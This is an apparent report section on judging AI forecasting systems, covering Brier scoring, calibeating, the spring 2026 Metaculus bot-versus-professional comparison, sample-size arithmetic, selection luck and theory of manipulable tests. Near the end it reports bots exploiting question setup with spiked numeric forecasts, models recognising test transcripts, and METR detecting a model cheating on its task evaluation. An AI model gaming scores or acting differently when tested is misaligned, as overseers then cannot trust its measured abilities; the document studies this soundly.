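Accuracy scores differ greatly between subjects. Astral Codex Ten compares good forecasters with someone who always says 50%. Prediction markets beat that person by 0.04 Brier points in sports, while the professionals did so by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches hard to predict, whereas some geopolitical questions are very easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5, without web access, 25 questions on each of six subjects. It scored 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports, so a rule that fails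 everyone above 0.2 would have passed it on geopolitics and failed it on sports.

Those figures are rough, both because 25 questions are few and because the scoring probably contains an error. Karkar and Chopra report that an older model, GPT-4.1, picked the right answer on 88% of the geopolitics questions and had a Brier score of 0.40. If the model says yes exactly when its probability is above 50%, the worst score it can get with 88% right is 0.34. Some of its confident noes were probably scored as confident yeses.

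A low score can also come from questions about events that rarely happen. If 3% of the events occur, someone who knows only that rate and says 3% every time scores 0.029. A sensible tester compares each score with what a constant forecast would have scored on the same questions, or with other people's scores on them. The public rankings compare forecasters with people, which makes the difficulty of the questions matter much less. An informed forecaster has the best expected Brier score on any set of questions, provided that nobody else has inside information, but a human can sometimes tie with it, for example by saying 50% on coin flips.

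### Beating a forecaster by correcting it

A system might beat the best human forecasters only because it has kept a record of their mistakes, so beating them doesn't necessarily show that it knows something they don't about the events being forecast.

The third forecaster in the table of 1,000 questions said 70% when the event happened 90% of the time and 20% when it happened 4.3% of the time. With hindsight, anyone could replace the 70% forecasts with 90% and the 20% forecasts with 4.3%. The calibration score would fall to zero, the refinement score would stay at 0.056, and the Brier score would drop from 0.085 to 0.056. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", which means beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's calibration score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) informally describes it as gaining calibration without sacrificing the expertise in the old forecasts.

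With hindsight this is trivial. Foster and Hart prove that a program can also do it as the questions come in, using a simple rule. Whenever the human gives a forecast, the program looks up all the earlier questions on which the human gave the same forecast and outputs the fraction of those events that happened. If the human has said 70% twenty times before and eight of the events happened, the program outputs 40%. The first time the human gives a particular forecast, the program can output any number.

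The program pays a little for not having hindsight. The tenth time the human says 70%, the program has to rely on the average of the first nine outcomes instead of the final average. Foster and Hart show that this costs at most 1/10 on the tenth use of a number, 1/11 on the eleventh, and so on, and these fractions add up slowly. After t questions, if the human uses k different numbers, the program's Brier score exceeds the human's refinement score by at most

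k × (ln t + 1) / t.

With two numbers and 1,000 questions, this is 0.016. The program would score at most 0.056 + 0.016 = 0.072, which beats the human's 0.085. This holds for any order of events, even if an adversary chose both the events and the human's forecasts. If the human uses eleven round numbers, the program has more to learn. The guarantee after 1,000 questions is then only 0.087, which is too weak to be useful here, and it takes about 10,000 questions to bring it down to 0.011. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that guarantees of this sort also exist for the logarithmic score.

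The same rule can improve only a little on a single well-calibrated expert, but when applied to several experts at once it can beat them all, even if each is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains exactly when two coins tossed overnight both land heads. One expert sees the first coin and another sees the second. Each says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which is the correct probability given what that expert has seen, and each has a Brier score of 0.125. A program that sees only their forecasts and the weather keeps a tally for every pair of forecasts. It soon finds that it has always rained when both experts said 50%, and never otherwise, so it starts to say 100% on those days and 0% on the rest, and its score falls towards zero.

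Real AI forecasting systems can draw on many other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions they receive the current price, and elsewhere they can search for polls, odds and pundits' predictions. AIA Forecaster applies the same kind of correction to its own output, using a curve that pushes every answer away from 50%. The curve changes the probability given to each group of questions but not which questions are grouped together, so any improvement it brings is in calibration.

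The program's forecasts are still better than either expert's, and a customer who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow should use them. But the program can't make a forecast when the experts haven't made theirs, and its corrections may be wrong on a subject where the experts make different mistakes. A record built this way supports trust only on questions that someone else has already forecast, and only on the kinds of questions where that person's errors are already known.

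A tester can check for this kind of borrowing by comparing the system's Brier score with the human forecaster's refinement score, because a program that only corrects that human's forecasts can't score below it. A system that beats the third forecaster's Brier score of 0.085 may only be correcting those forecasts, but one that clearly beats the refinement score of 0.056 must have some other source of information. If the system could have seen several people's forecasts, the tester has to group the questions by the combination of forecasts they received and compute the refinement score from those groups. Few records are long enough for this, since three forecasters who each use eleven round numbers can produce 1,331 combinations. It is simpler to keep the human forecasts secret until the system has answered.

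### The Metaculus comparison of spring 2026

Metaculus does keep them secret in FutureEval, its tournament series for AI systems, which it calls bots. In the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period.

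Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and ten bots into another, and used each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. To score the bots on a question, it divided the probability they had given the actual outcome by the probability the professionals had given it, took the natural logarithm, and multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If an event happened after the bots had said 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots lost 9.5 points.

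The bots averaged −1.25 points per question, about what they would have scored by saying 59.3% wherever the professionals said 60% and were right. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with the professionals leading by almost five points and with the bots leading by more than two. If the teams were equally good, the professionals would do at least this well about a quarter of the time (p = 0.247). Metaculus says the professionals won narrowly and warns against calling it a tie.

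| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Over the first four seasons the bots seemed to get no better, and Metaculus thinks their true level might have been about −15 throughout. The jump between the last two rows is about four times its standard error, far too large to be luck, so the bots have certainly improved. It is much harder to tell whether they have caught up with the professionals, and the evidence is mixed. On the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten professionals collected more points than any single bot. The bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but better on numeric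 ones (+3.5), where some bot makers have gained points in ways unrelated to accuracy. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against trusting these figures much.

The professionals also did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split that lopsided in the professionals' favour would happen less than 1% of the time. But a forecaster can win most questions and still be less accurate on average, so this result doesn't show that the professionals were more accurate. Suppose 100 events each have a 97% chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 97% every time while another says 99%. The second forecaster scores 2 points more than the first whenever an event happens, and 110 points less on the three or so occasions when it doesn't. On average, the second forecaster wins 97 questions out of 100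 but scores 1.3 points per question worse. That is about the size of the gap between the bots and the professionals, so a gap like theirs can depend on a few unlikely outcomes.

### How many questions it would take

The published interval contains enough information to work out how long a contest would have to be to confirm a gap of 1.25 points:

1. The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. For 99 questions that is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.82 points.
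2. The standard error is the typical spread of the score from question to question, divided by the square root of the number of questions. The spread is therefore 1.82 × √99, or about 18 points.
3. A one-sided test at the 5% level declares the professionals better if they lead by more than 1.645 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, their true lead must be larger than that by another 0.842 standard errors, which makes 2.487 in all.
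4. With n questions the standard error is about 18.15/√n. Setting 2.487 × 18.15/√n equal to 1.25 gives √n ≈ 36, and n ≈ 1,300.

A contest with 99 questions had only about a 17% chance of confirming a true gap of 1.25 points. It could reliably detect a gap of 4.5 points or more, which was enough when the bots trailed by 20. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a gap of 0.625 points would take about 5,200.

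Showing that two forecasters are equal also takes many questions, because a test can only show that the difference between them lies within some margin. Showing with the same confidence that the teams are within one point of each other would take about 2,800 questions, even if they were exactly equal. Calling the leading systems and the superforecasters on ForecastBench "statistically indistinguishable" is a much weaker claim.

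At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need more than four years to collect 1,300 questions. Nobody will be running the same system by then, because builders replace the underlying language model every few months and Metaculus lets them update their bots even mid-season. The final record would cover a series of systems, most of them retired, and customers would have to assume that the current one was at least as good as the earlier ones. That is probably true on average, but it may not be true for the particular subject a customer asks about.

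A tester could avoid the wait by asking more questions at once. Computers can generate thousands, and the bots would answer them all cheaply, but professional forecasters cost more and get tired.

### Rare events

The calculation above concerns average accuracy over ordinary questions. Checking a system's very low probabilities takes far more evidence, and customers often care about those the most. Suppose a system gives each disaster on a long list a chance of well under 1%, and a sceptic thinks the true rate is 1%. If the sceptic is right and the disasters are independent, the chance that none of n disasters happens is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So it takes about 300 non-events to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the rate.

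This assumes that none of the 300 disasters occurs. If one does, the tester can no longer rule out 1%, and needs about 470 questions in total with no second disaster.

The Brier score is nearly useless for such comparisons. If the true rate is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, and an insurer who relied on that forecast would charge ten times too much. Yet the mistake adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, while saying 70% when the true rate is 60% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A system could top a public ranking even if all its tail probabilities were wrong by a factor of ten. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors, but a tester still has to wait for enough rare events to happen.

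### Questions that share an answer

All these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. A tournament might ask whether oil will close above $80, above $90 and above $100, whether petrol will get more expensive, and whether a certain airline will issue a profit warning. One war in the Gulf could determine all five answers, so a forecaster who happened to expect the war would score well on every question because of one good guess.

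Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of questions. If N questions come in groups of m, and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, the record is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent questions. For 1,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, that is 270. The 1,300 questions needed to separate the bots from the professionals would become about 4,800. Adding more questions to each group soon stops helping. However many questions the tester asks about the same 100 underlying events, with a correlation of 0.3 they can never be worth more than about 333. This weakens the case for generating thousands of questions by computer, if most of them are about share prices in the same few weeks.

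Metaculus gives lower weights to some linked questions in the bots' tournament. Removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top, with the eighth and tenth swapped. The 99 questions in the comparison with the professionals all had equal weight, so the published interval may be somewhat too narrow if any of them were linked.

A comparison can also look more conclusive than it is when the competitors answer the same questions. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight language models, and the version that spent more effort on reasoning won all eight times. If the comparisons were independent and the extra reasoning made no difference, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. But all sixteen bots answered the same questions, so, as Metaculus points out, the eight results are not fully independent. A few questions that happened to suit long reasoning could have decided several of the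 pairs.

### Picking the winner afterwards

The public usually hears of a forecaster with a spectacular record because of that record. In January 2026 a trader on the prediction market Polymarket claimed to have turned $12 into nearly $100,000 in two months by winning sixteen bets in a row on the price of Bitcoin. BTC-ECHO's *Polymarket-Trader erzielt Mega-Gewinn aus nur 16 Wetten* quotes a sceptical reader who compared the streak to winning sixteen coin flips, with odds of about 1 in 65,000.

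The reader's odds are too long, since anyone who had doubled $12 sixteen times would have had $786,000. When prices are fair, no betting strategy changes the expected value of the trader's money. The chance of turning $12 into $100,000, about 8,300 times the stake, can therefore be at most about 1 in 8,300, because a higher chance would make the expected value larger than the stake. The Wall Street Journal analysed 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, according to Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*. If every one of them had tried this at fair prices, luck could have produced about 190 successes. If only one in a hundred had tried, there could still have been two. The trader published his reasoning before each bet, so he wasn't hiding failed bets on that account, but nobody would have written an article about him if he had lost the ninth bet.

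The Journal also describes a former line cook in Detroit who turned $2,000 into $41,000 on the rival market Kalshi by betting on snowfall and then on sports, then lost it all betting that a celebrity would say a certain word on television. Anyone looking for talented forecasters the day before that last bet would have ranked him near the top.

Most accounts lose money. Kalshi told the Journal that it had 2.9 unprofitable users for each profitable one, and CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 midterms lost money. On Polymarket, 0.1% of accounts took 67% of the profits. The Journal plausibly attributes this to professional firms with fast computers and expensive data, but a large enough crowd of gamblers would also produce a few enormous winners by luck.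 Separating skill from luck would require checking how the winners from one period did in the next.

A large profit can also depend on only a few events. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter writer, made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026, but almost half of it, $927,769, came from a single bet on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, according to Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?*. His method is better evidence of skill. He hired a software engineer to build tools that tracked how often Donald Trump used particular words and in what settings, and he used the results to place bets. A method that other people can examine is a better guide to his next bet than his total profit.

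Selection affects AI tournaments in the same way, though on a smaller scale. The top ten bots in the spring tournament had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 points, where zero is the average of all entrants, and their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide. If all 173 bots had been equally good, with independent errors of that size, the luckiest would have scored about 6 points, so the leaders were better than the field. But the scores of ten equally good bots would typically have spanned 6 or 7 points, and these ten spanned 5.7, so their order could be entirely due to luck. A company that advertises "first out of 173" has shown little more than that its bot belongs near the top.

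Builders can produce the same effect in private by testing, say, twenty versions of a system on 99 old questions and keeping the one with the best score. If the versions were equally good, with independent errors and the same spread as in the FutureEval comparison, the best scorer would on average look 3.4 points better than it is. That is nearly three times the gap between the bots and the professionals. Similar versions make similar errors, so the real inflation would usually be smaller, but a customer who sees only the winning version can't tell how much to subtract.

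A tester who knows the number of candidates can demand stronger evidence from each. To keep the overall risk of a false winner at 5% among 173 candidates, the tester must test each one at a significance level of about 0.03%, which takes roughly three times as many questions. Metaculus used a method that needs fewer questions for its contest with the professionals. It chose the ten bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared the teams only on the 99 that the professionals did answer, so any luck that helped a bot qualify didn't affect the comparison. Two of the ten bots that led the full tournament, including Cassi's, didn't make the team.

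## Assuming something about how the world works

A tester can also drop Premise 1 by ruling out some data-generating processes before the test begins. That premise covers even absurd processes, such as one in which it rains only on prime-numbered days. Scientists usually assume more about the world. An epidemiologist, for example, assumes that new infections come from earlier ones. Pomatto (2021) points out in *Testable forecasts* that most empirical work assumes a specific model of the data with a few unknown parameters, and works out which assumptions of this kind are enough to expose an ignorant forecaster.

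### When a class of processes is testable

Suppose the tester is sure that the true process belongs to some class, such as all coins with a fixed bias. The forecaster has to commit in advance to one process from the class, and the tester rejects anything outside it. Pomatto calls the class testable if, for any positive ε, however small, there is a test with three properties:

1. An informed forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever process in the class is the true one.
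2. For every strategy open to an ignorant forecaster, including randomised ones, there is some process in the class under which the strategy passes with probability at most ε.
3. The verdict comes after a finite number of outcomes, which the tester knows as soon as the forecaster has announced its process.

Property 2 means only that no strategy makes an ignorant forecaster safe from failing, not that such a forecaster will probably fail. If failing carries a penalty, a forecaster that judges each strategy by its worst case will decline to take the test, but one that likes to gamble may take it anyway.

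An ignorant forecaster can pass a test that only compares it with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is a 50% chance of rain every day, and a forecaster passes if its forecasts made the actual weather more probable than the benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1/1,024. In an example of Pomatto's, an ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It fails only if the weather follows the sequence it picked, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

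### A test with a coin

Now suppose the tester knows that the outcomes are independent flips of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. The forecaster has to name one bias and keep to it, so it can't use the trick with the impossible sequence. For a benchmark, Pomatto's test uses an imaginary Bayesian observer who knows only what the tester knows. Suppose this observer begins by treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the observer's probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% at the start, 67% after one head and 75% after two. The forecaster passes if the bias it named makes the whole sequence more probable than the observer's forecasts did. This is a likelihood-ratio test, and for 100 flips it works out as follows:

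1. The observer considers every total from 0 to 100 heads equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/101.
2. The forecaster therefore passes if the bias it named gives the actual total a probability above 1/101.
3. A bias of 70% does so for totals from 61 to 79. If 70% is the true bias, the total falls in that range about 96% of the time.
4. An ignorant forecaster who says 70% passes on the same 19 totals out of 101, and no other bias covers more than 21.
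5. If someone picked the coin's bias at random, every total would be equally likely, and no strategy could pass more than 21/101 of the time, or about 21%. So for any strategy there is at least one bias under which it passes 21% of the time or less.

With 10,000 flips the 21% falls to about 3%, while an informed forecaster passes more than 99% of the time.

Sandroni's theorem does not apply here because its proof relies on any mixture of processes being a process that an informed forecaster could announce. A mixture of coins with different fixed biases is not itself a coin with a fixed bias. The observer's forecasts change as the flips come in, whereas a coin with a fixed bias has the same chance of heads on every flip, so no forecaster is allowed to announce those forecasts.

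Pomatto proves that a class is testable exactly when an observer can spread belief over it (strictly, over the class and its limit points) so that the resulting average is almost completely different from every process in the class. This means that for each process, some event has probability near 1 under the process and near 0 under the average. In the coin example, a 70% coin is certain to have a long-run frequency of heads of exactly 70%, but the observer, who has spread belief over every possible bias, gives that frequency probability zero.

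The same kind of test works for Markov processes, in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's outcome. Pomatto also shows that no other kind of test does better. For a given number of outcomes and a given risk of failing an informed forecaster, some likelihood-ratio test minimizes the chance of passing that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee.

The class of possible processes needs many members that differ sharply from one another, so narrowing it doesn't always make testing easier. Stewart (2009) notes in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* that if the tester has narrowed the possibilities to two processes, an ignorant forecaster can pick one and pass about half the time. With ten processes, it can still pass about one time in ten.

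### Wider classes and what they cost

*Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) assumes only that the process has a pattern that someone could learn from data and then use to predict. A 2007 seminar announcement from the Technion, an Israeli university, says these processes include all those used in Bayesian statistics. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester then checks that prediction. A forecaster that knows the process can name a suitable date because it knows how long the pattern takes to emerge. Whatever date an ignorant forecaster names, some of the possible processes will show their pattern only later.

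In exchange for this generality, the tester lets the forecaster choose the date, which could be decades away. Pomatto (2019) describes a less obvious drawback in the working-paper version of *Testable Forecasts*. In a very large class of processes, the one that defeats an ignorant forecaster may be one that nobody would take seriously, so the possibility of it deters only an extremely cautious forecaster.

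Sandroni and Shmaya study exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, so wet, dry, dry is as likely as dry, dry, wet. Bruno de Finetti proved that every such process is equivalent to flipping a coin whose bias was drawn at random. Unlike in the class of fixed coins, the forecaster may be unsure of the bias and learn about it from the flips. The imaginary observer's forecasts now belong to this larger class. Averages of exchangeable processes are also exchangeable, so the minimax argument works again, and an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any sequential test that passes informed forecasters and ends by a fixed date.

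Sandroni and Shmaya get round this with an infinite record. The tester can then learn the bias exactly from the long-run frequency, work out from the forecasts which distribution the forecaster claimed the bias came from, and compare the two. With a long enough finite record, the tester can estimate the bias to any precision but still can't tell whether the forecaster is informed. A test that allows the forecaster to be uncertain about the bias therefore never reaches a verdict in finite time.

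Stewart gives up something different. His tester has a prior, meaning a probability for each possible process, and makes forecasts from it, updating as outcomes arrive. A forecaster passes if it meets two conditions:

- From some point on, its forecasts have always made the outcomes so far more probable than the tester's forecasts did.
- Its forecasts stay far enough from the tester's that the squared differences between them add up to infinity.

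The second condition stops an ignorant forecaster from passing by making a few wild guesses, getting ahead by luck, and copying the tester from then on. An ignorant forecaster is then certain to fail under the tester's prior, even if it knows that prior. An informed forecaster fails only when the tester's forecasts approach the truth quickly, in which case the tester has little use for a forecaster.

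Stewart applies this to the coin with every bias equally likely. The tester learns the bias, but the typical error after t flips shrinks only like 1/√t. The squared errors therefore shrink like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the informed forecaster passes. But the sum grows extremely slowly. With a fair coin, the squared differences between the tester's forecasts and an informed forecaster's total only about 3 after a million flips, and a tester who stopped there would have to guess whether the total would grow without limit.

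Stewart also argues that Premise 1 was never a reasonable demand. Any test that is sure to pass a forecaster who announces the true process, whatever it is, can be altered to fail anyone who announces one particular process Q. A tester who prefers the original test must think there is some chance that the true process is exactly Q, not just close to it. A tester who refuses the alteration for every possible Q must consider, for each one, a scenario in which that exact process has a positive probability. Stewart calls this a strong form of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds, and few people who buy forecasts are that cautious.

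### The Bayesian reply

A tester who is willing to put probabilities on processes can also put one on the forecaster being informed, and then ask how far a pass should change it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that an informed forecaster passes) / (chance that an ignorant one passes).

A pass is uninformative only if an informed forecaster and an ignorant one are equally likely to pass. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, argues that the whole literature is pessimistic largely because researchers refuse to use priors, and gives an example. A forecaster claims to know the probability of rain tomorrow. It passes if it says 50% or more and it rains, or if it says less than 50% and it stays dry. In the worst case, the true probability is 50%, and even an informed forecaster passes only half the time. An ignorant forecaster who chooses a side at random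 also passes half the time, whatever the weather. Someone who looks only at worst cases would conclude that the test is useless.

Suppose the tester thinks that every true probability of rain between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An informed forecaster then passes 75% of the time on average, and an ignorant one passes 50% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the forecaster is informed by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Silva reports that one failure raises the probability that the forecaster is ignorant from 50% to 75%, but this looks like a slip, since Bayes' rule gives 67%.

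A single day proves little, but the evidence accumulates. Take a tester who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the forecaster is informed, which is odds of 1 to 9, and suppose the true probability of rain varies independently from day to day:

| Record | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the forecaster is informed |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 1 | 10% |
| 1 pass in 1 day | 1.5 | 14% |
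| 15 passes in 20 days | 13.7 | 60% |
| 30 passes in 40 days | 187 | 95% |

Sandroni's theorem still holds here. An informed forecaster might have only a 50% chance of passing on a given day, so the theorem guarantees an ignorant one only a 50% chance. The tester has gained power by accepting that informed forecasters will often fail when the weather is hard to predict. If the tester instead insists on a 95% pass rate for informed forecasters under every process, a pass again multiplies the odds that the forecaster is informed by at most 1.05.

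That limit depends on ignorant forecasters using the strategy that passes. Suppose only one in ten does and passes 95% of the time, while the rest pass 20% of the time. Then 27.5% of ignorant forecasters pass. If 95% of informed forecasters pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a forecaster is informed by about 3.5, which raises a 50% belief to 78%. The tester has to estimate how common strategic forecasters are, which can be difficult. Stewart's test does not require this estimate.

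Silva's main result is a case in which Bayesian updating fails as well. Clients consult an expert one after another, and each has a private piece of information that makes sense only in combination with the previous client's. A client alone has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. A fake expert who knows only what the last client said can advise the next one correctly 75% of the time. If a real expert would also have been right 75% of the time, clients can watch the record forever without learning anything about whether theirs is real. Silva was thinking of the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard news from all over Greece. A company that sees the questions and documents of thousands of customers might be in a similar position, though its advice would still have been good.

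For customers who only want good advice, Olszewski and Peski's *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* describes a contract that makes no assumption about the process. The customer follows the expert's forecasts during a grace period, then dismisses the expert for good if the average payoff, after fees, ever drops below what the customer would have earned without advice. An informed expert brings the customer nearly all the benefit that an honest one could, and the customer loses almost nothing by hiring an ignorant one. This holds for customers who have unlimited patience and see the results of their decisions as they go, so it does not cover advice about a single distant event.

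### Which class would an AI forecaster belong to?

A tester can defend a restricted class for some subjects. Weather stations record long time series under physical laws that don't change, and epidemics spread in ways that epidemiologists have modelled for a century. ForecastBench's dataset questions also come from time series, so a tester could at least propose a class for them.

It is much harder to propose a class of processes for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. The tester could treat it as one more draw from the history of treaties, but would have to decide which treaties to count, and this choice would largely determine the probability. An AI forecasting system also doesn't specify a process. It gives only a number for each question, so no one can tell whether 2.2% for the treaty is consistent with a class of processes.

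Olszewski and Sandroni doubt that restrictions help much even with economic series. They say it is very difficult to show that a variable such as inflation follows any of the standard processes, and that a tester can at most hope to test such an assumption and reject it. They add that if the tester did know that the process was, for example, a series of independent flips of the same coin, the tester could work out the bias from the data without the forecaster. After 100 flips of the coin in the earlier example, the tester's own estimate has a typical error of about 5 percentage points. The forecaster's knowledge is therefore most valuable on the first flip, and the tester hardly needs it by the time the forecaster has passed the test.

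Their objection is strongest for simple classes. When a class has many unknown parameters, the tester may need far more data to learn the process than to check a forecaster who already knows it. But the tester still has to be right about the class, and human experts don't agree on the class for the subjects where people most want help from AI.

If the tester is wrong about the class, the test can reject a forecaster for knowing something the tester doesn't. Suppose the tester assumes a coin with a fixed bias, but a machine is flipping it so that heads and tails strictly alternate. One forecaster has worked this out and gives heads a probability of 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and so on. It is right every time, but the tester rejects it because a coin with a fixed bias has the same probability of heads on every flip. Another forecaster says 50% every time and passes comfortably, because exactly 50 of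 the first 100 flips are heads. Pomatto acknowledges that a test based on the wrong class may reject informed forecasters out of hand. This danger is greatest with a superhuman system, because its advantage might come from patterns that no human theory includes.

The tester can reduce this danger by ruling out as little as possible. Pomatto proves that for any benchmark process, the class of all processes sufficiently different from it can be tested to a chosen level of error, and that no larger class that contains it is testable. In practice the tester could fix a benchmark and pass any forecaster who gave the actual outcomes at least 1,000 times the probability that the benchmark gave them. If the benchmark is correct, no strategy has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The trick with the impossible sequence fails because it beats the benchmark only by a factor of 1,024/1,023. The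 forecaster who saw that heads and tails alternate would pass after ten flips against a benchmark that gives heads a 50% chance on every flip.

An informed forecaster fails this test if it knows little that the benchmark doesn't already include. If the benchmark is 50% and the true probabilities are always 60% or 40%, an informed forecaster needs about 340 independent questions on average to get ahead by a factor of 1,000. If they are always 90% or 10%, it needs about 19.

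A bad benchmark also makes the test too easy. If it rains on 30% of days and the benchmark forecast is always 50%, someone who forecasts 30% every day will pass in about three months without knowing any meteorology. A pass shows only that the forecaster has information that the benchmark lacks, so the tester should use the best benchmark available. For ForecastBench's market questions, that is the market price.

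## Whether an AI system would forecast to pass the test

Premise 2 requires a forecaster that knows the test and aims to pass it. Information about the test is easy to get. Metaculus, for example, publishes a guide to its scores, and bot makers read it. It is less obvious that a computer program aims at anything.

### Strategic behaviour without a motive

A system might forecast to pass intentionally, by reasoning about what the test rewards and choosing its numbers to match. Training can produce the same behaviour without any intention. If developers try thousands of versions of a system and keep the ones that pass, they also keep whatever habits helped those versions pass, including habits that have nothing to do with knowing about the events. Even if the system does not forecast to pass, a developer who wants a high ranking can adjust its answers before submitting them.

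Sandroni's theorem depends only on a forecaster's behaviour. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* defines a manipulable test without mentioning goals or beliefs. The forecaster that kept a running error and announced 0, 0.5 or 1 would pass the test of averages even if a thermostat produced its numbers. So the theorem applies whether or not a language model wishes to deceive anyone.

What training and selection are likely to produce depends on the test. Suppose a builder keeps the versions with the best calibration. A version can achieve calibration by balancing its past errors, so one that does only this could survive alongside versions that know something. Suppose instead that the builder keeps the versions with the lowest Brier scores on a wide range of questions. No ignorant forecaster can guarantee a score below 0.25, so balancing past errors helps little, and most of the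 survivors will be versions that found information about the events, even though the builder was still selecting for a test. Premise 2 is therefore dangerous mainly in combination with Premise 1, when every informed forecaster can pass the test.

Selection also guarantees less than the theorem's strategy, which passes on every possible sequence, because a version selected on last year's questions has only had to pass on last year's outcomes. The known strategies for calibration choose each forecast by looking at the forecaster's earlier errors, so a system that treats each question as a separate job can't use them unless somebody gives it its record. The developer has that record and a reason to care about the ranking, so at present a person is the most likely to forecast strategically.

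### Spikes on whole numbers

The clearest example comes from the spring 2026 bot tournament, in which outside developers competed for $50,000. On a numeric question, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, each forecaster spreads its probability over a range of numbers and scores well if it puts a lot of it close to the answer. Metaculus had launched some of these questions as if any decimal were a possible answer. Some bot makers realised that the answer had to be a whole number, so they made their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" because of its many spikes.

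The advantage can be large. Suppose a bot and a rival make the same forecast about Airbus, but the rival submits a smooth curve while the bot concentrates its probability in narrow bands around the whole numbers. If the bands cover a tenth of the range, the bot's probability density at the true answer is ten times the rival's. Under a logarithmic score, that gives the bot the same advantage as assigning 90% to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question when the rival assigned 9%.

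Human forecasters couldn't easily copy the trick because they enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen, while bots submit theirs through software. When Metaculus discovers the trick, it converts the question to a type that allows only whole numbers. The spiked forecasts weren't dishonest, since Airbus delivers only whole aircraft. But they earned points by taking advantage of how Metaculus had set up the question, and someone reading the scores would have taken those points as a sign of knowledge about aircraft.

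Competition for prizes also encourages forecasters to distort their probabilities. Suppose a hundred entrants all say, correctly, that an event has a 70% chance, and the best score on this one question wins a prize. A newcomer who also says 70% can only tie, but one who says 75% has a 70% chance of winning outright, even though the expected Brier score is worse by 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments gave entrants this kind of incentive because only the top few places earned money. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) likewise notes that truthful forecasting isn't the best strategy for someone who cares only about winning. Forecasters competing for rank usually want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), people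 have done so in real contests.

A forecaster has less to gain from exaggerating when there are hundreds of questions, because exaggerating on all of them will probably worsen its total score. These distortions can add to a score, but they can't make an ignorant forecaster win, because most of a winning score has to come from knowledge.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models may be able to notice a test without a developer's help. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

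Some models also exploit the way a test is scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

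Neither finding is about forecasting. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, and left open whether models behave differently as a result. A system in a public forecasting contest doesn't need this ability, because every question is openly part of the contest. The ability would matter if a system gave its customers different forecasts from the ones it submits to contests, but Li and colleagues did not look for that.

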